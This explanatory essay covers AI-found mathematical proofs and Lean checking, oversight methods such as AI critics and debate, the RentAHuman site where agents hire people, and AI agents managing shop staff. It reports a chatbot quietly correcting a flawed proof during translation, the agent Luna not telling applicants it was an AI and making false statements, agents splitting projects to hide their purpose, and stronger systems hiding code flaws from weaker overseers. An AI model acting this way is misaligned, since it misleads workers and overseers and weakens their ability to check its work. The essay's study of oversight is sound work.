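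In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof shows that the number of these operations for a table with *n* rows must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power *c*(log *n*)^(4/3), for some constant *c*. This eventually exceeds any fixed power *n*^k, which equals 2 to the power *k* log *n*. To rely on the Lean version, a reader has to confirm that it defines the permanent and the permitted operations correctly. If the file had left out multiplication, the theorem would have been trivial, but Lean would still have accepted it.

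AI systems can help to compare a Lean statement with the original, but they make mistakes too. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, which finds Lean statements that might match a result in a paper and asks a language model whether they do. Mickus and Petkevičius cite its test of two models. When Gemini 3.8 Flash reported that somebody had formalised a result, it was wrong 17.9 per cent of the time, because the Lean statement was weaker than the paper's. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognised only 52.4 per cent of the formalised results. A mathematician could reasonably accept the matches GPT-6 Sol reports and check the rest herself.

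Even when the statement is right, the proof in Lean may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A student who had written the faulty proof and saw only that Lean accepted the translation might conclude that her own argument was sound.

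Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper needs control of four more derivatives of a function than it bounds. The Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. The main theorem is proved either way, but a mathematician who borrows the stronger estimate from the paper relies on a result that Lean has not checked. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in all possible mathematical texts, though the meaning of a particular statement, such as the Riemann hypothesis, can still be easy to settle.

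Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) predicts that people will seize on small differences of this kind to declare the AI proofs false. He notes that Lean gives more assurance than journals normally demand. He is right about the theorems, but the differences do matter, mainly to people who want to learn from the written proofs or build on their intermediate steps.

Outside mathematics and software, it is usually hard to state formally what needs to be proved. A proof checker such as Lean could confirm that a hospital's dosing program never exceeds the maximum dose a doctor has entered, but not that this maximum is safe for the patient, because nobody has formally defined "safe for this patient".

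### What mathematicians do now

When an AI system can find a proof and a computer can check it, mathematicians still have to decide what to prove. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) is an early example. A mathematician directed the AI system that wrote all the Lean code, and remained responsible for ensuring that each statement expressed the intended theorem.

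In other projects people do more of the checking. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solved a problem that had been open for decades. The task is to connect a set of towns by cable as cheaply as possible, given the cost of laying a cable between various pairs of them. Their method takes time proportional to the size of the network and, unlike an earlier method that was equally fast, makes no random choices. Aaronson reports that they credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

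Simplification helps other people check and use a result. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic puzzles. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs of somewhat weaker results, and advises readers to start with O'Donnell's. OpenAI also arranged for three theorists, including the two who had proposed the hypothesis, to verify and study its proof.

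People can sometimes improve on a machine's result once they understand it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

A person can check every step of a proof without gaining this kind of understanding. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student he spent many hours checking all of a difficult manuscript. When his supervisor then asked him for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow writes, "I had nothing." People who use Lean are in much the same position. Aaronson argues that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them, some of practical value, unless people are content to leave that to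 AI as well.

Gasarch predicts in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that people will eventually read the AI proofs, fix them where necessary and write enlightening versions. But AI can do part of that work too. Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and got one. People may be needed for longer to decide whether a formal statement captures what they meant, because that depends partly on what they want to know.

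These changes also make it harder to identify mathematicians who understand their subject, since an author can now publish a proof without following it. Computational Complexity's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) recommends university hiring guidelines from a group of theorists. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and would test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly than before. That would also help Hardwig's layperson find a real expert.

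### Counting failures

Most decisions have no formal proof, but people can often see afterwards whether a machine was right. If they record the outcomes, they can estimate how often it might fail, even if it has not failed yet.

Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* in each case, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^n. The highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. For small failure rates, that value is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean cases, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, because a machine that failed at that rate would get through 3,000 cases without a failure only about one time in twenty.

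A single failure in *n* cases raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16 per cent for 3,000 cases. The machine would then need about 4,750 cases in total, with no second failure, to bring the limit back to 0.1 per cent. The limit is also higher if reviewers miss some failures, as the Utah example showed.

The cases must be independent too. If 3,000 X-rays come from 300 patients, and a program tends to read all of a patient's images correctly or none of them, the record counts as only about 300 cases and the limit is 1 per cent.

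A more serious problem is that future cases may not resemble past ones. A program might handle 3,000 routine appointments without an error, in a clinic that then starts to take emergencies. If emergencies make up 2 per cent of the new cases and the program fails in half of them, its overall failure rate is at least 1 per cent, ten times the limit that its record supported. A new version of the program may also behave differently, so its owner can't simply apply the old version's record to it.

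The same problem limits what people can learn from a clean record about the risk of betrayal. A record of 3,000 clean cases rules out failure rates above 0.1 per cent, the threshold in the earlier betrayal example. But if only one case in a thousand offers a real opportunity for betrayal, the record includes about three such cases, which rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent. Nobody will ever have 3,000 comparable cases for decisions as rare as whether to go to war.

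Records can also mislead if people see only the successes. According to Fortnow, OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it was given in the effort that produced the October papers. The failures don't weaken the proofs, since each proof can be checked on its own, but hidden failures would matter a great deal in judging a stock-picking program. If someone runs 1,024 programs that guess at random whether a share price will rise or fall each day, about one of them will be right ten days in a row. The owner can then advertise that program's perfect record, so a buyer should ask how many programs the owner tried.

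### Learning what the machine knows

Another approach is to teach people what the machine has learned until they can judge its work themselves. This is difficult when the machine is opaque, as the strongest chess programs are.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They compared its internal activity on lines of play it preferred with its activity on plausible lines it rejected, which gave them patterns that might correspond to chess concepts. They kept the patterns that a weaker program could learn from examples and that human games did not already express well.

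Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts. They studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in those positions, then attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and practice may account for some of the improvement. But the experiment is evidence that even the best human players can learn ideas that a machine developed without human help.

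The method has limits as a check on the machine. The researchers discarded any concept that the weaker program couldn't learn, so the grandmasters may never have seen the ideas people would find hardest to follow. The test also measured how often the players chose AlphaZero's move, so a player could score well by learning one of the program's mistakes along with its insights. In chess she would discover the mistake by playing games, since the rules decide who has won. A doctor who had learned a diagnostic rule from a program would have to see what happened to patients, and an adviser on a 30-year investment might retire before the results were known.

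Mathematicians are better placed to learn in this way, because Lean has already ruled out false theorems. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games proof alien, but she expected people could learn a lot from it. She can study its construction for new ideas without worrying that the theorem is wrong.

### AI critics and debates

If a person can't check an answer and has no time to learn the subject, another AI system may be able to show her where to look. She could also read the reasoning that the first system wrote out before it answered, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that such reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models do.

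In the simplest arrangement, one AI system produces work, a second lists possible faults in it, and a person decides which are real. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model at OpenAI to criticise computer code. On code containing naturally occurring AI errors, evaluators preferred the model's criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63 per cent of the time. The model also found more bugs than the human reviewers did, but it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Human reviewers who used the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. A critic can therefore raise a reviewer's catch rate, but the false bugs it reports may also raise the reviewer's false override rate.

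*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes having two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than either. Each system tries to win. Suppose the question is whether a 300-page contract allows a customer to cancel. One system cites clause 12, which allows it. The other points out that clause 87 removes the right after the first month. The judge now has to read two clauses instead of 300 pages. The researchers hope that exposing a falsehood will usually be easier than defending one.

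In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether debates between AI models help judges answer questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story but the judges could not, although a tool confirmed whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent of the time without help. Weaker AI models acting as judges scored 76 and 48 per cent.

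Part of the benefit comes from having an opponent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used human debaters on a similar task. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, but 74 per cent when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. That adviser was about as unreliable as Shaw and Nave's rigged chatbot, which also had no opponent.

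However, the judges in these experiments were at a disadvantage mainly because they hadn't seen the story. They could have understood it, and a genuine quotation often settled the matter. Judging is harder for someone who has all the information but can't follow the reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, included tasks of this kind, such as mathematics, with weaker AI models as judges. The judges still did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned a side at random. But when they had the same information as the debaters, they didn't do consistently better with debate than by answering alone.

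Debate can also fail when a mistake is hard to locate. In *Debate update*, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano (2020) described debates in which a dishonest side built a long argument with a flaw somewhere in it. The honest side could be sure the conclusion was wrong but unable to point to the faulty step, so the judge had no simple question to settle. Another problem arises when the two sides are copies of one model. They may share a mistake, in which case neither will raise it. They might also share an aim that conflicts with the judge's, and have no reason to expose each other.

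A judge also has a better chance of overseeing a debater who is not too far ahead of her. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how often weaker AI systems could successfully oversee stronger ones in four games, with help from systems of intermediate ability. They measured general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead expects to score about ten points out of eleven. With a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, but only 10.0 per cent of the time when the stronger system tried to hide a malicious flaw in computer code. The success rates fell further as the gap widened. These figures come from a model of simple games, so they are a poor guide to exact rates elsewhere, but they support Redwood Research's advice to hand work to systems only slightly more capable than the job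 requires.

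## How AI agents hire people for single tasks

Programs have been able to hire people since 2005, when Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs such as labelling a photograph. A developer could write code that sent a picture to the market, waited for someone to describe it and paid them a few cents, much as the code would call any other software function. Amazon named the market after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. Users of the finished product often did not know that people were doing part of the work. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri called this hidden labour "ghost work" in a 2019 book.

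With Mechanical Turk, a developer usually decides in advance when the program will ask for help and what it will ask. An AI agent can decide both for itself. If it is planning a shop opening and can't tell from the web whether the sign is up, it can write a request for someone to go and look. The agent may know far more than that person about retail and planning law, but it can't see the sign, so it has to rely on what the person reports.

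Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for single tasks, in February 2026. Becher (2026) reports in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* that Liteplo, a software engineer, built it in a day and a half with AI-written code.

### From search to payment

The company's instructions for agents, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, use the example of collecting a parcel from a post office for $35. The agent first registers an account by itself, using a name and an email address, or links itself to a human operator's account. It then searches people's profiles, which list their skills, location and hourly rate.

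If the agent finds someone suitable, it can message her or hire her directly. Otherwise it posts the task with a description, a price and the proof required, and people apply. One listing can offer up to 500 places, so an agent could hire ten people to hold signs in Times Square with a single request. The agent reads the applications and accepts or rejects each one.

Payment is the step most likely to involve a person. A standard account gets a link to a card payment page, normally meant for the agent's operator. The site then holds the money in escrow until the client approves the work. Larger business accounts can pay after the work is done.

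The worker collects the parcel and sends proof, perhaps a photograph that records the time and place. The agent or its operator checks that the proof matches the task, then releases the money. A dissatisfied client can open a dispute, which freezes the payment until the site's staff decide. If the client does nothing, the site can still pay the worker. In one example in the instructions, it does so automatically two days after the deadline.

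Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, notes that the company's documents allow for a person who supervises the agent and approves payments. That person may not add much, because if the operator pays for whatever the agent proposes, the agent has in effect made the hiring decision. Kokotajlo calls this a decision handoff.

### Who posts the tasks

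Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the site's 303 public listings on 20 February 2026. Of these, 32.7 per cent had come through programming channels and the rest through the ordinary web page. The share from programming channels fell to 24.3 per cent after the launch week. The share posted by AI agents could be higher or lower than these figures, because agents can also use the web page and people can also use programming channels.

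Some posters were almost certainly automated. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under three different names, including "Claude". Other listings gave workers a web address for their results that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a person writing to strangers would be unlikely to make. An account called Clawdia posted a listing for someone to stand outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 and hand a particular person a cold soft drink. Another account wrote "I need a body" in a listing that offered $90 for the design of a robot shell.

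Workers could not reliably tell what kind of client they had. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including every one that had used a programming channel. By the end of May the labels were more varied. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) found that 676 of 779 listings (87 per cent) had a human label, 72 had an agent or bot label, and 31 were labelled "other". Users or the site supply these labels, and outsiders cannot verify them.

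Liteplo agrees that people post most of the listings, describing them in an El País interview as "humans who run or use agents" (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*). That could mean a person writes the whole task and has an agent post it, or gives the agent a goal and never reads the tasks it writes. Neither study can show how common each arrangement is.

### Abuse

Mehta and Deshkumar found listings that appeared to seek help with six kinds of abuse: fraudulent accounts, impersonation, gathering information about places or people, manipulating social media, bypassing login checks, and cheating referral schemes. People rather than agents had posted some of these listings, using the web page.

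Classifying a task as abusive often required a guess about its purpose. Seven of the twelve listings in the information-gathering group asked workers to phone an institution and confirm its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar interpret these listings as part of a system that could collect intelligence automatically, but the calls may have been meant to keep an online directory up to date. The task involving a soft drink in Barcelona was also classified as a security concern.

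The site seemed to have no moderation at the time. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules, such as searching for telltale phrases, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings with one false alarm. However, they wrote the rules after classifying the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. Posters could also reword their requests to evade the rules.

### What workers have to prove

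An agent that cannot visit the post office has to judge the work from what the worker sends. YeckehZaare studied what clients ask for in task listings that were public on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. Two people independently checked each listing for 13 requirements, and a third settled their disagreements.

Physical action was required in 48.5 per cent of the listings. Written confirmation was the most common form of proof, at 57.8 per cent, but 30.9 per cent of listings required proof of the worker's identity and 24.4 per cent required workers to use their own account on another service. About a fifth required the worker to supply work or evidence, or be available, on separate occasions.

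YeckehZaare also scored each listing from 0 to 5 for how demanding it was. A request for a photograph starts at 2, and one for proof of identity starts at 4. A listing gains a point if it requires more than one type of evidence, another if it combines physical action with proof or repeated checks, and another if the worker must post publicly or use her own account. A request for a photograph of a shop front scores 3, because the worker has to go there. If the agent also asks for proof of who took the picture, the listing scores the maximum of 5.

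By this measure, 56.2 per cent of listings scored 4 or 5. The figure depends heavily on YeckehZaare's decision to give identity requests a score of at least 4, which was not based on asking workers what they found intrusive. Proof of identity includes anything that identifies the individual worker, not just a passport. Some requirements were also part of the job, such as sending a video when the client wanted one. Of the 779 listings, 404 had already been cancelled, so they record what clients asked for rather than what workers gave them.

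A worker can learn little from the advertised price about what she will have to give up. Two $10 tasks may look alike until she reads that one requires her name and a video of her face. Clients also have a growing reason to ask for several kinds of evidence, because a worker can now use AI to fake a photograph of a shop she never visited.

Agents might be expected to demand more than human clients, because they can't go and look for themselves. YeckehZaare compared listings with an agent or bot label with those labelled human:

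| Requirement | All 779 listings | Agent or bot label (72) | Human label (676) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical action | 48.5% | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photograph | 37.1% | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeated checks | 19.4% | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| Score of 4 or 5 | 56.2% | 58.3% | 55.9% |

The comparison is exploratory, and YeckehZaare leaves the differences for a later study to test. The 72 listings came from only 20 display names, and half of the listings came from one name. Repeated checks appeared in just 3 of the other 36 listings, a lower rate than among human clients. The type of task may also explain much of the difference in physical action, because 30 of the 72 listings were for field research, which usually involves going somewhere, whoever the client is. The two groups' overall scores hardly differed.

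### Tasks without a stated purpose

Pérez Colomé describes a listing that offered €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. The listing gave no reason, and the person who did the job had no way to find out. The client may have wanted footage to train a robot, or may have been testing the site for fun.

The purpose of a task is harder to see when a client splits one project among many workers. Suppose an investor asks an agent to find out whether a supermarket chain is in trouble. The agent could pay one person to photograph the shelves at a branch in Leeds, another to count customers entering a branch in Hull, and a third to record how often lorries arrive at a warehouse. Each worker has an ordinary errand, and only the agent can put the answers together. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) warns that an agent could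 track a private individual in the same way, through errands that each look harmless.

Workers can't refuse a task because of its purpose if they don't know what the purpose is. In an ordinary company, an employee asked to help with something shady can often work out what is going on from colleagues and paperwork, and may then object or tell someone. The more people a bad project needs, the more likely one of them is to do so. If every worker sees only a harmless errand, the project can use hundreds of people without this risk.

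Secrecy can also make the work worse. The person photographing shelves in Leeds may walk past a notice that the branch will close in March and not mention it because nobody asked about notices. A worker who knew what the investor wanted would have sent a picture of the notice, and might also have asked for more than $10.

Employers have long hidden their purposes from workers, and a human client can do so on any freelance site. According to JURIST, the difference is that an agent can write and distribute hundreds of small tasks in the time a person takes to write an email. It may matter more that an agent with a broad goal can invent errands its operator never reads. A human client who divides up a project normally knows both its purpose and what each worker has to do, but when an agent divides it up, there may be no person who knows both. This also makes it harder to decide who is legally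 responsible.

Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that the site label automated clients accurately, show which channel each listing came through and warn workers about risky kinds of task. These measures would help workers find out what sort of client they have, but not why the client wants the results. Checking listings one by one would not help much either, since a task such as counting customers in Hull is harmless in itself. The site could look for patterns across all of a client's listings, but its own instructions let an agent create several identities and switch between them. Payment records might still connect these identities if the same operator paid for all the tasks.

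### How much paid work there is

Most people who sign up are unlikely to earn anything. When Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, the site reported 539,000 registered workers. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, or one for every 45 workers, and clients had filled few of them. The median listing offered $25 per worker, but some of the listings with the most places offered only about $1, so a typical place may have paid much less.

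According to Becher, Tani put the number of completed jobs at more than 5,500 by March, when about 590,000 people had registered. Even if each job went to a different person, fewer than one in a hundred of them had found work. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing, and Parolari mentions users who received hardly any offers or had trouble getting paid.

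Workers can also go unpaid if they do a task before the client accepts their application. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The client gained a follower but never accepted the application, so no payment was due. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many clients were getting free work in this way, though some may have closed listings they no longer needed.

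The number of sign-ups seems to reflect publicity more than demand for workers. RentAHuman had 539,000 registered workers within three weeks of its launch, while the press was covering it widely. JURIST puts the number at 776,000 for July, and the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles in early December. About two-thirds of the total had joined in the first three weeks, and very few since the summer. Some people registered without ever expecting to work. The Iranian lawyer who wrote JURIST's commentary signed up mainly out of curiosity, and learned while doing so that paid tasks were not available in Iran.

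Some of the jobs also serve as publicity. In October a person stood in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", and earned $70. The client was Peter Weiler, an artist who wanted to try the site. Becher cites a Wired journalist's complaint that start-up founders were closely directing supposedly autonomous agents to promote their companies.

According to Liteplo's profile on the website of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, monthly recurring revenue reached $20,000 within two weeks of the launch. That figure may be a poor measure of how much agents were spending on human labour. Recurring revenue usually comes from subscriptions, and the subscription Becher describes is a $9.99 monthly fee for a verified account, while clients pay no flat fee. About 2,000 subscribers would account for the whole sum, and many of them may have been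 people looking for work.

So the sceptics are right that this market is small and that most clients are people. But the automated listings show that software can already do most of what a client does, from writing the task to collecting the result. Whether many agents will hire people this way depends on how much work they have that is worth paying for.

### The company's case that AI will create work

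Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* sets out the company's argument that AI will increase demand for human work. Agents can write code, use software and spend money, but they cannot pick up supplies or photograph the inside of a shop. As they take on larger projects, they will need people to do these physical tasks. The company says it has already handled such tasks, and is testing its service in an AI-managed laundromat.

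AI agents could create a great many small jobs by making them cheaper to arrange. Suppose a client would pay up to $15 for a photograph of a shop and a worker will take it for $10. If a manager on $40 an hour needs 15 minutes to find and instruct the worker, the photograph costs $20 and the client won't order it. If an agent can make the arrangements for $1, the photograph costs $11 and the worker gets a job that would not otherwise have existed.

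The argument doesn't show that these jobs would outnumber those that AI removes elsewhere, or that they would pay well. A worker competing with 44 others for each place is in a poor position to ask for more than $10. Just over half of the listings YeckehZaare examined required no physical action, so the people doing those tasks may soon compete with the agents themselves. Some of the physical work may not last either. One job the company offers is recording household chores to train robots. If the training succeeds, it will reduce the need for people to do chores.

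## What happened when AI systems managed human staff

Someone who works in a shop every week needs a manager more than someone hired for a single errand does. Managers set aims, hire people, schedule their shifts, monitor and rate their work, and sometimes dismiss them. Companies used software for several of these tasks long before AI agents could conduct a job interview. Using software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers is called algorithmic management.

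### What software already did

Ride-hailing apps such as Uber's offer each driver the next trip, set the fare and record the route. Passengers rate the driver, and the company may close a driver's account if the average rating falls too low. In Amazon's warehouses, scanners record how fast each worker handles items and how long passes between scans. In a letter that became public in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon described a system that generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without a supervisor's input. People still chose the targets and wrote the rules, and Amazon said that supervisors could override the system.

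Software that follows fixed rules can dismiss a worker even when nobody intended it. The Conversation describes how this happened to a worker named Diallo, whose former manager had not renewed his contract on a new computer system. Other automated systems then treated him as sacked, and his managers could neither explain what had happened nor overrule the systems.

Workers fare better when they can challenge a system's rules before they take effect. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research on ClueBot, a program that removed suspected vandalism from Wikipedia and sometimes overruled human editors. Editors objected publicly for weeks while Wikipedia was deciding whether to approve the bot. Its developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to contest its judgements. Warehouse workers seldom get to debate a system before their employer installs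 it.

Fortune (2025) reported that some human managers were asking chatbots whether to dismiss people, and that few employers had given them coherent guidance. An AI agent can go further by holding interviews or answering an employee's excuses itself. The fullest evidence comes from two businesses set up by the startup Andon Labs. An agent called Luna runs a shop in San Francisco, and one called Mona runs a café in Stockholm.

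| Function | Ride-hailing and warehouse software | Luna and Mona |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | People set the targets | People set the overall goal, and the agents chose stock |
| Hiring | Little beyond routine checks | Wrote adverts, interviewed people and made offers |
| Scheduling | Assigned trips and tasks | Handled rotas and approved leave |
| Monitoring | Tracked location and speed | Luna used security cameras and attendance records |
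| Rating | Combined customer scores or measured output | Luna assessed an employee's record when asked |
| Dismissing | Could trigger it under fixed rules | Luna recommended it once, and people carried it out |

### From a vending machine to a shop

Andon Labs says in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that it builds autonomous organisations to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm. It began with Vending-Bench, a test in which language models run a simulated vending business. Anthropic says that the economic value of models depends partly on whether they can work for days or weeks without human intervention, and that a small shop in its office was a simple way to test this.

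Claudius, the agent that ran that shop, lost money. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Anthropic's employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes below cost, and it described itself as a person wearing a blue blazer. A later version with a better model and better tools largely stopped losing money, but Anthropic still found it naive about contracts and impostors. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded a similar agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

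Those experiments mainly tested how an AI agent dealt with customers. Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026, also tested how one dealt with employees. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to AI Directory, Luna's tools included a company credit card, a phone line, email, internet access and security cameras. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compares Luna's role to a chief executive's. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the human staff greeting customers and restocking shelves.

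Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. Some received an offer after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they lacked retail experience. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, and said that putting this in the advert would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". This may well have been true, but it is a reason to tell them, because anyone who would turn down the job because an AI runs the shop needs to know before accepting it.

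SUCCESS reports that Luna offered the women it hired $2 an hour less than the man. This is weak evidence of bias, because Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal and the gap could reflect experience or negotiation. But anyone who approved the offers one at a time could easily have missed the gap.

Luna also used the cameras to watch staff. After seeing footage of an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour, it changed the staff handbook. A human manager might have done the same, but only after being in the shop or spending hours looking through recordings. An AI agent can check footage easily, so it can notice small lapses that a person would never see. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists this surveillance along with false statements Luna made about the shop.

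### Eggs, tomatoes and toilet seat covers

Many of Luna's errors happened because it lacked information that anyone in the shop could see. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because of a menu of locations on a review site. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

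Mona had similar trouble in Stockholm. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona's first week of ordering. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", where customers could see them.

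The baristas knew less than Mona about most subjects but more about their own kitchen. They could correct Mona about the oven because it asked them, or at least listened, and because it had no reason to defend the order. But once the canned tomatoes had arrived, the staff could only joke about them. The café would probably have saved money if Mona had asked the staff to check orders before it placed them.

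Staff can't make up for the machine's mistakes if they have no authority to act. In June two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs at Andon Market, where customers order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna. Luna was offline, and the employee on duty had not been authorised to take cash or a card. The visitors spent about two weeks emailing Luna about failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

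Neither business has made a profit. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that by mid-May the café had spent most of its budget of just over $21,000 and taken about $5,700 in sales. Mona had nevertheless handled most of the regulations and staffing needed to open it. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports Luna's claim that the shop could turn a profit within three months, which its founders thought unlikely. The balance given in LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) implies that the shop had lost about $39,000 by August, but LobsterBlog appears to be an AI-written newsletter that summarises other reports, so this figure should be treated with some caution.

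### An employer that always said yes

Andon Labs reviewed about four months of its agents' decisions about staff. Luna and Mona had approved all 26 requests for leave, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder. Seven of these requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed, according to LobsterBlog. The agents also gave no warning for 27 unexcused late arrivals, and Luna tended to reply "no worries".

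Luna paid more than the market rate and raised its offers when applicants asked. It once offered to send an employee money through a payment app where it had no account.

Leniency can harm the people it is meant to help. One employee asked to work every day in May to save for a car, and Luna agreed, which may have broken California's rules on days of rest. Luna later wrote, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." This is weak evidence of why it agreed, since models can give plausible but wrong explanations of their behaviour. A simpler explanation is that developers train assistants to be helpful to whoever is writing to them, which can favour an employee who asks for Friday off over a colleague who hasn't written but will have to cover the shift.

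The staff disagreed about what it was like to work for Luna. "It's the easiest job I've ever had," one told Pirate Wires (2026), describing Luna as almost a non-entity. He was more worried that it couldn't make the shop profitable. An Israeli report, ynet's *לראשונה* (2026), quotes other employees who found working for an AI nauseating and disgusting.

### The dismissal

On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee. In a post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company said this was the first such case it knew of, but also called it "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act".

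Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before it hired the employee. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna formally recorded only six of these late arrivals. Once, when working alone, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late. The employee also bought personal snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

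Luna failed to apply its rule because it had lost track of the handbook. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for months has to keep most of its records in storage and look them up when relevant. The handbook was still in storage, but nothing prompted Luna to search for it. Goryachev points out that Luna had the policy, the shift records and the authority to act on them, yet a person had to notice the problem.

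A member of Andon Labs' staff eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna found the rules but recommended only a warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* calls this a formal warning, while TechFeed calls it a verbal one. The staff member then pointed out that the employee had already had several formal discussions, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the full record and recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee. Luna had advised telling the employee in a conversation, so a person had to do it.

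Reports differ on how much Luna had done beforehand. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* says Luna had issued escalating warnings and arranged extra training. That is hard to reconcile with 27 late arrivals and no warnings, unless the warnings came after the period Andon Labs reviewed.

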